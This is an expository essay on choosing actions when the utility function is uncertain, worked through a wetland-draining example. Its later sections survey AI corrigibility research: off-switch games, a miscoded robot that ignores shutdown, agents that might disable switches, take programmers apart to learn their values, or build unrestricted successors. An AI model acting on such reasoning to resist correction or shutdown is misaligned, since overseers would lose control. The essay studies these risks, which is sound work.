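# Robust decision-making when the utility function may be wrong

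## Three kinds of uncertainty and one worked example

Decision theory studies how to choose between actions under uncertainty. Its standard tool is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest utility on average across its possible outcomes. This requires the right utility function, which often nobody has. A guardian may have to decide for a patient who never said what mattered most, and a computer program that acts for its users works from a guess about what they want. Writers in economics, ethics, operations research and artificial intelligence have proposed conflicting rules for choosing an action in such cases.

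### Utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic calculation with an umbrella. A walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and unburdened if it does not (utility 10). The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of each outcome times its utility:

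EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

If the utilities change to 2 for wet, 4 for dry with the umbrella, and 8 for dry without it, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Ranking the outcomes from worst to best is therefore not enough to settle the choice, and the utilities must also measure how far apart the outcomes are.

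In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved where such numbers can come from. They considered a person's preferences over lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
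- Continuity: if M lies between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M, in the same proportion, with any third lottery leaves the preference between them as it was.

The theorem is that a person meets all four conditions exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries as the person does.

The proof shows how to build the function. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and playing a lottery with a chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. In the umbrella example, being dry with the umbrella lies halfway between the worst and best outcomes on the first set of numbers, so *p* is 0.5. On the second set it lies a third of the way up, so *p* is one third.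 Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so it is worse than taking the umbrella on the first set of numbers and better on the second.

Preferences determine the utility function only up to a strictly increasing affine transformation, as the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) states. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged, so the zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of zero and unit is harmless with a single utility function, but Boutilier (2003) warned that decisions that average over a distribution of utility functions are sensitive to how each one is represented.

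The theorem also assumes a person who can rank every pair of lotteries. Someone who does not know what a wetland is worth may have no such ranking, or may have one and suspect that it is mistaken. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), a machine learning paper, acknowledges the same problem with loss functions, which are utility functions with the sign reversed. The loss follows in principle from preferences that satisfy the axioms, but it can be hard to know in practice, and one option is to treat the loss itself as random.

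### Risk, ambiguity and uncertain utility

The walker faces *risk*, because the weather is unknown but its probabilities are known. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on decision theory for economists, distinguishes risk from *ambiguity*, where the decision maker does not know what weights to put on rival probability models. Daniel Ellsberg imagined two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix of the two. People typically prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, since red and black would each need a probability below one half.

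Risk and ambiguity both concern facts. A person can know all the facts and still not know how good the outcomes are. We call this *uncertain utility*. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) gives the example of parents who know everything relevant about their child and still wonder how valuable a child's autonomy is. The doubt may be about a parameter, such as how steeply to discount future well-being, or about the principle of evaluation itself, such as whether to take a utilitarian or an egalitarian view. Either way, the decision maker has several *candidate utilities*, each of which might be right, and may assign them *weights*, which are their probabilities of being right.

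We can easily rewrite this third kind of ignorance as ignorance about a state of the world. Let the state θ be 1 if the first candidate is right and 2 if the second is, and let *U*(*o*, θ) be the utility of outcome *o* under the right candidate. An action with a certain outcome then gets one number per state, just as leaving the umbrella got one number for rain and another for sunshine. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* writes utility in this form, which it notes is common in statistical decision problems. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, call it natural to "think of each possible payoff function as a state", because people care about how well they do and not about the external states themselves.

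Dekel and colleagues wanted to infer a person's possible future tastes from behaviour rather than assume them. Suppose a diner must choose today the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knew her future tastes, she would value a menu with two dishes exactly as much as a menu with only the better one. If she strictly prefers the longer menu to each dish alone, she is acting as if she were unsure what she will want. The economist David Kreps had shown that such preferences can be represented by adding up the utility of the best dish on the menu under each possible future taste, but many different sets of tastes could fit the same behaviour. Dekel and colleagues proved that the set of tastes is essentially unique if menus can contain lotteries over dishes and each possible taste obeys expected utility.

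The weights are harder to recover. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that tastes cannot be distinguished from beliefs about them in the standard representations, because putting a larger weight on one taste has the same effect on choice as scaling up its utilities. For beliefs about facts, economists traditionally solve this problem by assuming that utility is the same in every state, so that choices reveal a unique probability (*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, 2022). That assumption doesn't help when the states are themselves different utilities.

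Dietrich and Jabarian go further and object to folding values into states at all. They argue that it undermines a theory built from two independent ingredients, beliefs and values. The objection is strongest against attempts to infer the weights from behaviour. A person can still state weights and a common scale and do the arithmetic, as Dietrich and Jabarian do themselves, but the weights then rest on judgement, with no observed choices to check them against.

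Some philosophers think uncertainty about value should play no part in a decision. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their evidence about the facts, not on their beliefs about the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. Brian Weatherson argues that someone guided by moral beliefs has a fetish for rightness itself instead of caring about the things that matter. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs counted, moral ignorance would be an excuse, which she denies. The usual reply is that nobody can act on the true principle without knowing which one it is. Abelard Podgorski adds that when a person's moral and factual beliefs are correlated, ignoring the moral ones sometimes leads to an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.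 Externalism may be right about some sense of "ought", but it gives no usable guidance to someone who must choose without knowing which principle is true.

The main question is how to treat the state once it is in the model. One can average over it, decline to give it probabilities, or give it probabilities but distrust them. Even people who agree on averaging can disagree about what to average, as an example from Dietrich and Jabarian shows. Option 1 has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one valuation and 0 on another, and the two valuations are equally likely to be right. Option 2 is a coin flip between an outcome worth 4 on both valuations and an outcome worth 0 on both. Each option thus offers an even chance of 4 or 0. Suppose that both valuations penalise gambles and give the coin flip a value of only 1. Averaging the two valuations of each option, which is the usual procedure, yields 2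 for option 1 and 1 for option 2. This procedure penalises uncertainty about facts but not uncertainty about value. Dietrich and Jabarian define three other ways of averaging, which score the options 2 and 2, 1 and 1, or 1 and 2.

### The wetland

This example leaves out factual uncertainty to focus on uncertainty about value. A landowner can drain her wetland, farm only its edge, or do nothing. She knows exactly what each action will do, including how much grain she will harvest, which birds will leave, and how high the river will rise, but she does not know what the wetland is worth. Under the first candidate utility function, u1, the wetland matters little and good farmland matters more. Under the second, u2, losing the wetland is a disaster. She gives u1 a weight of 0.9 and u2 a weight of 0.1.

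| Action | u1 (weight 0.9) | u2 (weight 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain it | 100 | −400 | 50 |
| Farm only the edge | 40 | 30 | 39 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing has a utility of zero under both candidate utility functions, and the example assumes that one unit stands for the same amount of good under each. Draining then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−400) = 50, and the edge has an expected utility of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39.

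A small change in the weights can reverse draining's lead. If *w* is the weight on u1, draining scores 500*w* − 400 and farming the edge scores 10*w* + 30. The two are equal at *w* = 430/490, or about 0.878, and below that the edge scores higher. At a weight of 0.87, draining scores 35 and the edge 38.7. Moving 0.01 of weight from u1 to u2 lowers draining's score by 5 points and the edge's by only 0.1, because the two utility functions assign very different values to draining and similar values to farming the edge. The ranking also depends on how bad draining is under u2. With the weights held at 0.9 and 0.1, it flips if draining is worse than −510 under u2. The decision to drain the wetland can therefore depend on whether the weight on u1 is 0.90 or 0.87, and few people could justify so fine a distinction in their confidence in a view about the value of nature.

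An action is *safer* here if less is lost when a candidate utility with low weight turns out to be right. This differs from the everyday sense of having a predictable result, in which all three actions are equally safe. It also differs from doing as little as possible, since farming the edge beats doing nothing under both candidates. Farming the edge is safer than draining because it is 60 worse than draining if u1 is right, while draining is 430 worse if u2 is right. At the stated weights, farming the edge has an expected utility 11 points lower than draining.

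Maximising expected utility can favour caution. In Frank Jackson's example, a doctor, Jill, is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a utility of 90 to the partial cure, 100 to the full cure and −100 to death. Drug A then has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others 0, so Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would be better. Averaging favours the cautious choice here because death is as likely as a cure. The landowner thinks the disaster much less likely, so in her case averaging favours draining.

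There are five views on what she should do. The orthodox view is that she should maximise expected utility across the candidate utility functions, which with her weights means draining. A more cautious view is that she should rely only on rankings that all the candidates share, so she can rank the edge above doing nothing but cannot rank draining against either. Under the worst-case rule, she scores each action by the lowest utility any candidate gives it and chooses the action with the highest score, which is the edge, at 30. She could instead restrict how hard she optimises by starting from a trusted way of choosing, such as copying a careful neighbour, and departing from it only by a limited amount. Or she could settle on one utility function, treat it as known, and be risk-averse, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average.

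## Maximising expected utility over the candidate utilities

On the orthodox view, doubt about value works like any other doubt. The landowner should therefore average over the candidate utilities and drain the wetland. Boutilier calls the resulting score "expected expected utility", because it averages once over outcomes and again over utility functions.

### The case for averaging

A simpler rule is to act on the most probable candidate and ignore the others. Some moral philosophers defend this rule, called My Favorite Theory, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that its advice depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She assigns 60% probability to utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% to a theory that forbids it, so under the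 rule she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and assigns 30% to each. The theory that forbids killing is now the most probable, so under the rule she should not kill, even though she is still 60% confident that killing is right. Averaging avoids this problem because two copies of a candidate, each with half the weight, together add the same amount to the total as the original did.

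Gustafsson and Torpman, who defend the rule, count two theories as one if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which the theories differ. MacAskill and Ord reply that almost any favourite theory then becomes very improbable. Someone may be 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more than equal benefits to the better off, but so unsure how much more that she could have 98 theories at 1% each. If she gives the remaining 2% to utilitarianism, the rule requires her to act as a utilitarian, because utilitarianism is her most probable theory.

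MacAskill and Ord propose instead to maximise expected *choice-worthiness*. An option's choice-worthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it, and the expectation weights each theory by its probability. Suppose Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human produces 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it does not count at all. Splitting the drug is then worth either 98 or 49, an average of 73.5, while each of the other options averages 50. A rule that follows a single theory would never split the drug, because splitting is not the best option under either view.

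This calculation requires each theory to measure how much better one option is than another, and all the theories to share a common scale, which is the harder condition to meet. MacAskill and Ord restrict their claim to cases where both conditions hold, and the wetland example assumes that they do.

There is also an axiomatic argument for averaging. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, considers someone unsure which *axiology*, or theory of what makes outcomes better, is true. Suppose that every candidate axiology and the person's overall ranking of options satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Suppose also that the overall ranking meets a Pareto condition, which roughly means that it respects whatever the candidates agree on. Riedener proves that the overall ranking must then have an expected utility form. The argument depends most on the assumption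 that the overall ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. A landowner who declines to compare draining with farming the edge violates completeness, which is one of those conditions, so the theorem does not apply to her.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility, part 4* discusses the complete class theorem, which supports the use of probabilities. Roughly, if no alternative, including randomised choices, beats an action under every candidate, then that action maximises expected utility for some set of weights on the candidates. In the wetland case, draining is best when the weight on u1 is above 0.878, farming the edge is best below that, and doing nothing is never best. A landowner who refuses to state any weights and farms the edge is therefore choosing as if her weight on u1 were 0.878 or less. The theorem does not imply that she ought to have such a weight, but if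 she denies having one, it gives her a reason to explain how she is choosing instead.

### The averaging identity

Averaging has a consequence that surprises many people who hope that doubt will make an agent careful. Let *wᵢ* be the weight on candidate *uᵢ*. The weighted sum of the expected utilities of an action *a* is

Σᵢ *wᵢ* Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) *uᵢ*(*o*)

The probabilities of the outcomes do not depend on which candidate is right, so we can add in the other order:

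Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) Σᵢ *wᵢ uᵢ*(*o*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) *ū*(*o*)

Here *ū* is the mean utility, a single, ordinary utility function that gives each outcome the weighted average of its scores. The landowner's mean utility is 50 for the drained wetland, 39 for the farmed edge and 0 for the untouched wetland. Someone who was certain of those three numbers would make the same choice as she does.

Disagreement among the candidates affects the choice only through the mean, so uncertainty alone does not make the rule more cautious. If u1 gave draining 60 and u2 gave it −40, the average would again be 50, although the possible disaster would be a tenth as large.

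The same holds for a sequence of choices. A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a proof by Ramachandran and Amir to show that, when the reward function is uncertain, the policy with the highest expected total reward is also optimal for the average reward function. (A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation.)

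In *All I know is Goodhart*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong writes the true utility as *U* = *V* + *W*, where *V* is the proxy utility that someone wrote down and *W* is its unknown error. He shows that if every error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the agent maximises *V* as if it were perfect, however large the errors are. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, says that such an agent "sums over all this uncertainty and plunges straight ahead on the maximizing action".

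The identity holds only if each candidate values a gamble at its expected utility, so it does not cover the two gamble-averse valuations in Dietrich and Jabarian's coin-flip example. The agent must also have nothing more to learn about which candidate is right. The identity does not determine the shape of the mean utility, which depends on the candidates and their weights. An agent that averages can still be cautious, but only because of the prospect of learning, the shape of the candidates, or the prior over them.

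### Learning which utility is right

Suppose an ecologist can tell the landowner for certain which candidate is right before she acts. With probability 0.9 she hears that it is u1, drains the wetland and gets 100. With probability 0.1 she hears that it is u2, farms the edge and gets 30. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93, compared with 50 if she drains the wetland now. She should be willing to give up as much as 43 units for the answer. In general, the value of finding out is

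Σᵢ *wᵢ* maxₐ *uᵢ*(*a*) − maxₐ Σᵢ *wᵢ uᵢ*(*a*)

where *uᵢ*(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a* under candidate *i*. This is never negative, because she can always ignore the answer. It shrinks as she becomes more confident. With a weight of 0.99 on u1 the answer is worth only 4.3.

Advice is worth less to her when it is less reliable. Advice from an ecologist who names the right candidate 80% of the time is worth 23.6 units, but advice from one who is right 55% of the time is worth nothing. Hearing "u2" from the less reliable ecologist would lower her weight on u1 only from 0.90 to about 0.88, so she would still drain.

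The prospect of learning also gives her a reason to avoid what she cannot undo. If she will find out next spring which candidate is right, she can farm the edge this year and still drain later, whereas draining now throws the information away. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out the best policy for an agent in this position. Their agent knows only a distribution over reward functions until a human reveals the true one. If the chance of this happening is *p* at each step, the agent should treat a state as worth

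(1 − *p*) × (mean reward in the state) + *p* × (average, over the possible reward functions, of the best value attainable from the state)

The second part is a reward for keeping options open. It gives a robot a reason not to push a crate into a corner if it could never get the crate out. This reason disappears as the expected date of the revelation goes to infinity, and the agent can then do no better than maximise mean reward. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that values its own options may stop people from correcting it, since correction can interfere with its current objective.

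In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, which it does not know. It can take an action with utility *U*, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0, so waiting is worth the expected value of the larger of *U* and 0.

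If a robot contractor has the landowner's weights and can only drain the wetland or do nothing, draining at once is worth 50. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 if the landowner knows which candidate is right and can stop the work, so the robot gains 40 by leaving its off switch enabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. They point out that the same reasoning shows that information never has negative value.

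People make mistakes, though, and the robot has to allow for them. If the landowner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 90 − 130*e*, which beats draining at once as long as *e* is below about 0.31. A robot with a weight of 0.99 on u1 would be much less patient and would stop waiting once *e* exceeded about 0.04. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they showed that the gain from waiting is

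Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, the distribution that follows from updating the prior on the evidence. Making the robot less sure than the evidence warranted increased its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

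The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Arbital gives the more vivid example of a sufficiently advanced agent that might take its programmers apart to find out what they value. Once the agent had learned all it could, it would have no reason to consult anyone, and the averaging identity would again describe its behaviour.

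A robot may also know things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The code is for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is running. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on the old version and −1 on the new one, and running new code is worth −5 on the old version and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always asks, the user's best reply is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the assistant act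 without asking half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the user more information makes the assistant defer less.

*Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, lists conditions under which an agent of this kind will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

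A more basic difficulty is that the robot must have the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a reply to the off-switch result, describes a game in which a programming error removes the robot's deference. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general model behind the off-switch game.) The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A correctly programmed robot learns from the human's advice and avoids the risky action when θ is 1. But in 10% of cases a sign error makes the robot compute the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Since both are more than 1, nothing the robot could learn about θ would change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average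 payoff by 2.5 per game. No game yields more than 2, so the human loses on average.

An off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no reason to. Carey compares this with a robot whose program forces it to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. Even this protection fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

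Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problems. A contractor that gave u2 zero probability would see nothing to gain from asking the landowner, and no evidence could change its mind, since Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. If it also thought that she sometimes makes mistakes, it would prefer to drain the wetland without asking. The off-switch theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct too, and people want an off switch mainly for when something in the robot has gone wrong. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior and the reward function are both wrong.

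*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single total with a strict ranking of several utilities, in which the task utility only decides between options that the safety utilities rank equally. The paper proves that, in a class of problems where the agent can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward, no single reward function makes an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. Under the ranking, no gain on the task could make up for a loss on safety, whereas an average always allows some such trade.

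### The shape of the candidates

Even an agent that expects to learn nothing may choose a middle course if that course has the highest mean utility. In Armstrong's example, a robot can move one square to the left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate utility gives it 1 for every turn it spends on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot gives these utilities weights of 50.1% and 49.9%. A turn on the left therefore has a mean utility of 0.501 and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot should go left and stay there forever.

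It seems wrong that a difference of 0.2 percentage points should make the second candidate irrelevant. Armstrong replies that, before anyone knew which candidate would get the larger weight, the policy had the highest expected utility under both. An even chance of getting every turn gives each candidate a higher expected utility than sharing the turns, because a robot that went back and forth would waste turns in between. On this view, the policy is best for two utilities that are linear and in direct competition, and we object to it because we suspect our own values are not like that.

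Diminishing returns change the result. Suppose that after *n* turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log *n* + 1), and that the robot discounts future rewards. Armstrong finds that the best policy then keeps returning to both squares for any nonzero weights. If each candidate utility were instead the square root of the turns spent on its square, and the robot had 100 turns to divide with no penalty for moving, it would spend about 50.2 on the left and 49.8 on the right.

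The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. If another square had a utility of 0.7 per turn under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, its mean utility would be about 0.60, and the robot would prefer it to either extreme. But if a square had a utility of 1.5 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second, the mean would be about 0.70, and the robot would go there despite its negative utility under the second. Farming the edge is a compromise of the first kind, and it loses to draining only because the landowner's weights are so uneven.

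Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, builds a richer mixture for an agent that knows which variables might matter but not which of them do. He divides the variables into three groups. Linear variables are good in proportion to their amount. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, make everything in the first group worthless if they fall below zero. Disaster-prone variables, such as the absence of suffering, do exponentially growing harm as they fall below zero. Each candidate utility picks some variables from every group and has the form

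*U* = (sum of its linear variables) × (1 if all its necessary variables are at least 0, otherwise 0) − (sum of *e*^(−*v*) over its disaster-prone variables *v*)

The agent averages all such candidates with equal weight. Suppose that one of five possible necessary variables matters, and one of ten possible disaster-prone ones. Letting one necessary variable go negative eliminates the linear part of a fifth of the candidates, so the agent loses 20% of that part of its expected utility. Letting a disaster-prone variable fall to −10 lowers expected utility by a tenth of *e*^10, or about 2,200. The agent will try very hard to avoid that, although it thinks the variable has only a one-in-ten chance of mattering.

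An agent that was certain of the mean utility would behave the same way, so the caution here doesn't come from a special rule. Armstrong argues that the mixture is also robust to some mistakes. If the designer thinks two disaster-prone variables matter when only one does, the penalty doubles, which changes little compared with the exponential. Putting a variable in the wrong group is far more serious. If the designer lists suffering as a linear variable, the agent may accept a lot of it in exchange for something else.

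### What the prior allows for

The weights themselves can carry a warning. In the symmetric case above, the agent maximised the proxy *V* because positive and negative errors cancelled. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong adds a single piece of knowledge, Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. Consider a nail factory where *V* counts straight pieces of metal and *U* counts usable nails. A powerful agent that maximises *V* will produce enormous quantities of metal and hardly any nails. If the designer expects this sort of thing, then the true utility must be higher under some ordinary default policy than under the policy that maximises *V*. Since *U* = *V* + *W*, this means

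E[*W* | default] − E[*W* | maximise *V*] > E[*V* | maximise *V*] − E[*V* | default] ≥ 0

The prior must now exclude every error *W* that violates this condition. The remaining errors no longer cancel, so the agent maximises *V* plus their average instead of *V* alone. The condition also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more powerful, since it can then push *V* further above its default level.

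A commenter on the essay objected that the agent might find a different policy that scores almost as high on *V* but that the condition doesn't cover. Without some knowledge of how errors under one policy relate to errors under another, the warning applies only to the policy it was given for. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information is of limited use.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a prior that covers situations nobody has listed. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −*L*, a large negative number it has never seen. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. If it assigns probability *q* to a scheme leading to −*L* forever, the scheme is worth at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*. With *L* = 999, a probability of 0.002 brings this bound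 down to −1. Whenever the agent's best available value drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a *mentor*, a trusted policy such as a human operator. It also follows a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved one theorem about capability and another about safety. The capability theorem assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment and that true rewards are never negative. Under those conditions, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. The comparison excludes mentors the agent almost never samples. For any margin ε above zero, the expected number of the first *T* steps on which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than *T*^(2/3 + ε), so the fraction of such steps shrinks towards zero. The expected number of times the agent hands over control for safety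 is bounded, however long it runs.

The safety theorem measures how novel a moment is by the probability that a randomly generated computer program, reading the history so far, halts exactly there. This probability is high when a short program can single out the moment, for instance as the first time that some simple event occurs. The theorem guarantees that, for some constant *C*, the agent lets a mentor act whenever this probability is at least *C*/(*L* + 1). When the agent acts for itself, it chooses an action that keeps the probability below that level. So if a program of *K* bits can recognise some kind of catastrophe, and *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *c*) for another constant *c*, the agent will never cause a catastrophe of that kind unless a mentor has already done so.

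This is a strong guarantee from an agent that simply maximises expected value at almost every step. However, the agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it may never achieve things that its mentors cannot. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the *L* required. Ebtekar and Cohen add that no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

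The landowner could similarly move 0.01 of weight from u1 to a third candidate, under which draining is worth −10,000 and the edge is worth 30. Draining would then score 89 − 40 − 100 = −51 and the edge 38.9, so a candidate with a weight of 0.01 would reverse her decision. Whether this is prudent or arbitrary depends on why she chose −10,000 and not −1,000, which would have left draining ahead by 0.1.

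### Armstrong's claim about conservative rules

Someone who prefers a conservative rule to averaging, such as ranking actions by their lowest score, must have a reason to think that averaging will go wrong. Generalising from his mixture, Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that this reason can always be used to improve the average instead, though he says he has not fully proved it. The designer should ask how bad the problem would be and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it, then adjust the candidates and weights to match. The resulting mixture should do at least as well as the conservative rule.

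In the landowner's case, the claim seems right for any reason she can state. If she is drawn to the edge because she thinks people underrate nature, she can lower her weight on u1 to 0.87, and averaging will then favour the edge too. She will also know what would change her mind, because at that weight she should switch back to draining if its value under u1 were 105 instead of 100. A rule based only on the lowest score would keep her on the edge however high that value was.

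One commenter proposed a counterexample in which an enemy has hidden a limited number of landmines, and every route a vehicle could take crosses some places where a mine might be. The driver cannot predict where the mines are, but knows that the enemy wants to hit the vehicle. The sensible approach is to work out the most harmful placement of the mines and plan for that, which is much more like worst-case reasoning than averaging. But the driver has a reason to expect the worst, because the enemy is trying to cause it, and a Bayesian can include that reason in the prior. The landowner has no such reason, because nobody chose the wetland's value in order to hurt them.

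Armstrong concedes that people may be bad at building such mixtures, so a cruder rule might be safer in practice. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, doubts that we can trust a prior over utilities. Armstrong also accepts that no mixture helps if every candidate omits something important, because an agent that optimises hard will often push whatever it ignores to an extreme. If neither u1 nor u2 included the welfare of the villages downstream, no choice of weights would protect them from the flood.

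## Acting only where the candidate utilities agree

A landowner who cannot say whether her weight on u1 is 0.90 or 0.87 can still be sure that farming the edge is better than doing nothing, because both candidate utilities rank it higher. They rank draining differently. If she should rely only on rankings that all the candidates share, she has no preference between draining and farming the edge, and rationality does not require her to invent a weight to get one.

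### Utility without completeness

This view drops completeness, the first of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and keeps the other three. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was appropriate or even convenient, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought that none of the conditions describes real people accurately, but that completeness is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". For example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, yet be unwilling to name the exact chance at which the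 two are equally good, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to name one.

Aumann represented such preferences by a single utility function that is higher whenever the person prefers something. Nobody can recover the preferences from that function, because it also ranks pairs that the person does not. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, used a set of utility functions instead. They proved that preferences satisfy the remaining conditions exactly when there is a set *U* such that, for all lotteries *p* and *q*,

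*p* is at least as good as *q* if and only if E[*u* | *p*] ≥ E[*u* | *q*] for every *u* in *U*

This is the *expected multi-utility representation*. The standard theorem is the special case in which one utility function is enough. The continuity condition is slightly stronger than usual, and the outcomes must form a compact space, such as a finite list or all sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) showed that a version for lotteries with finitely many possible results holds if the set of all outcomes is countable, and can fail if it is not.

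A 2002 draft of the paper gives the full proof, which is about changes from one lottery to another. Independence implies that whether a change is an improvement depends only on how it shifts probability among outcomes, not on the starting lottery. It also implies that any combination of improvements is an improvement. The improvements therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. A flat surface can then separate any given change outside the cone from all the improvements. Each such surface corresponds to a utility function under which that change is a loss and no improvement is a loss. Together these functions make up *U*.

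The set is unique only in a limited sense, because the ranking stays the same after multiplying any member by a positive number, adding constants, or including weighted sums of the members. The landowner therefore doesn't need to put the utilities on a common scale, as averaging would require.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent between draining and the edge, a small bonus for one would make her prefer it. But adding 10 to the value of draining under both candidates would leave the two actions unranked, because draining would still be far worse under u2. Its value under u2 would have to rise by 430 before both candidates ranked it at least as high as the edge.

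### Stochastic dominance

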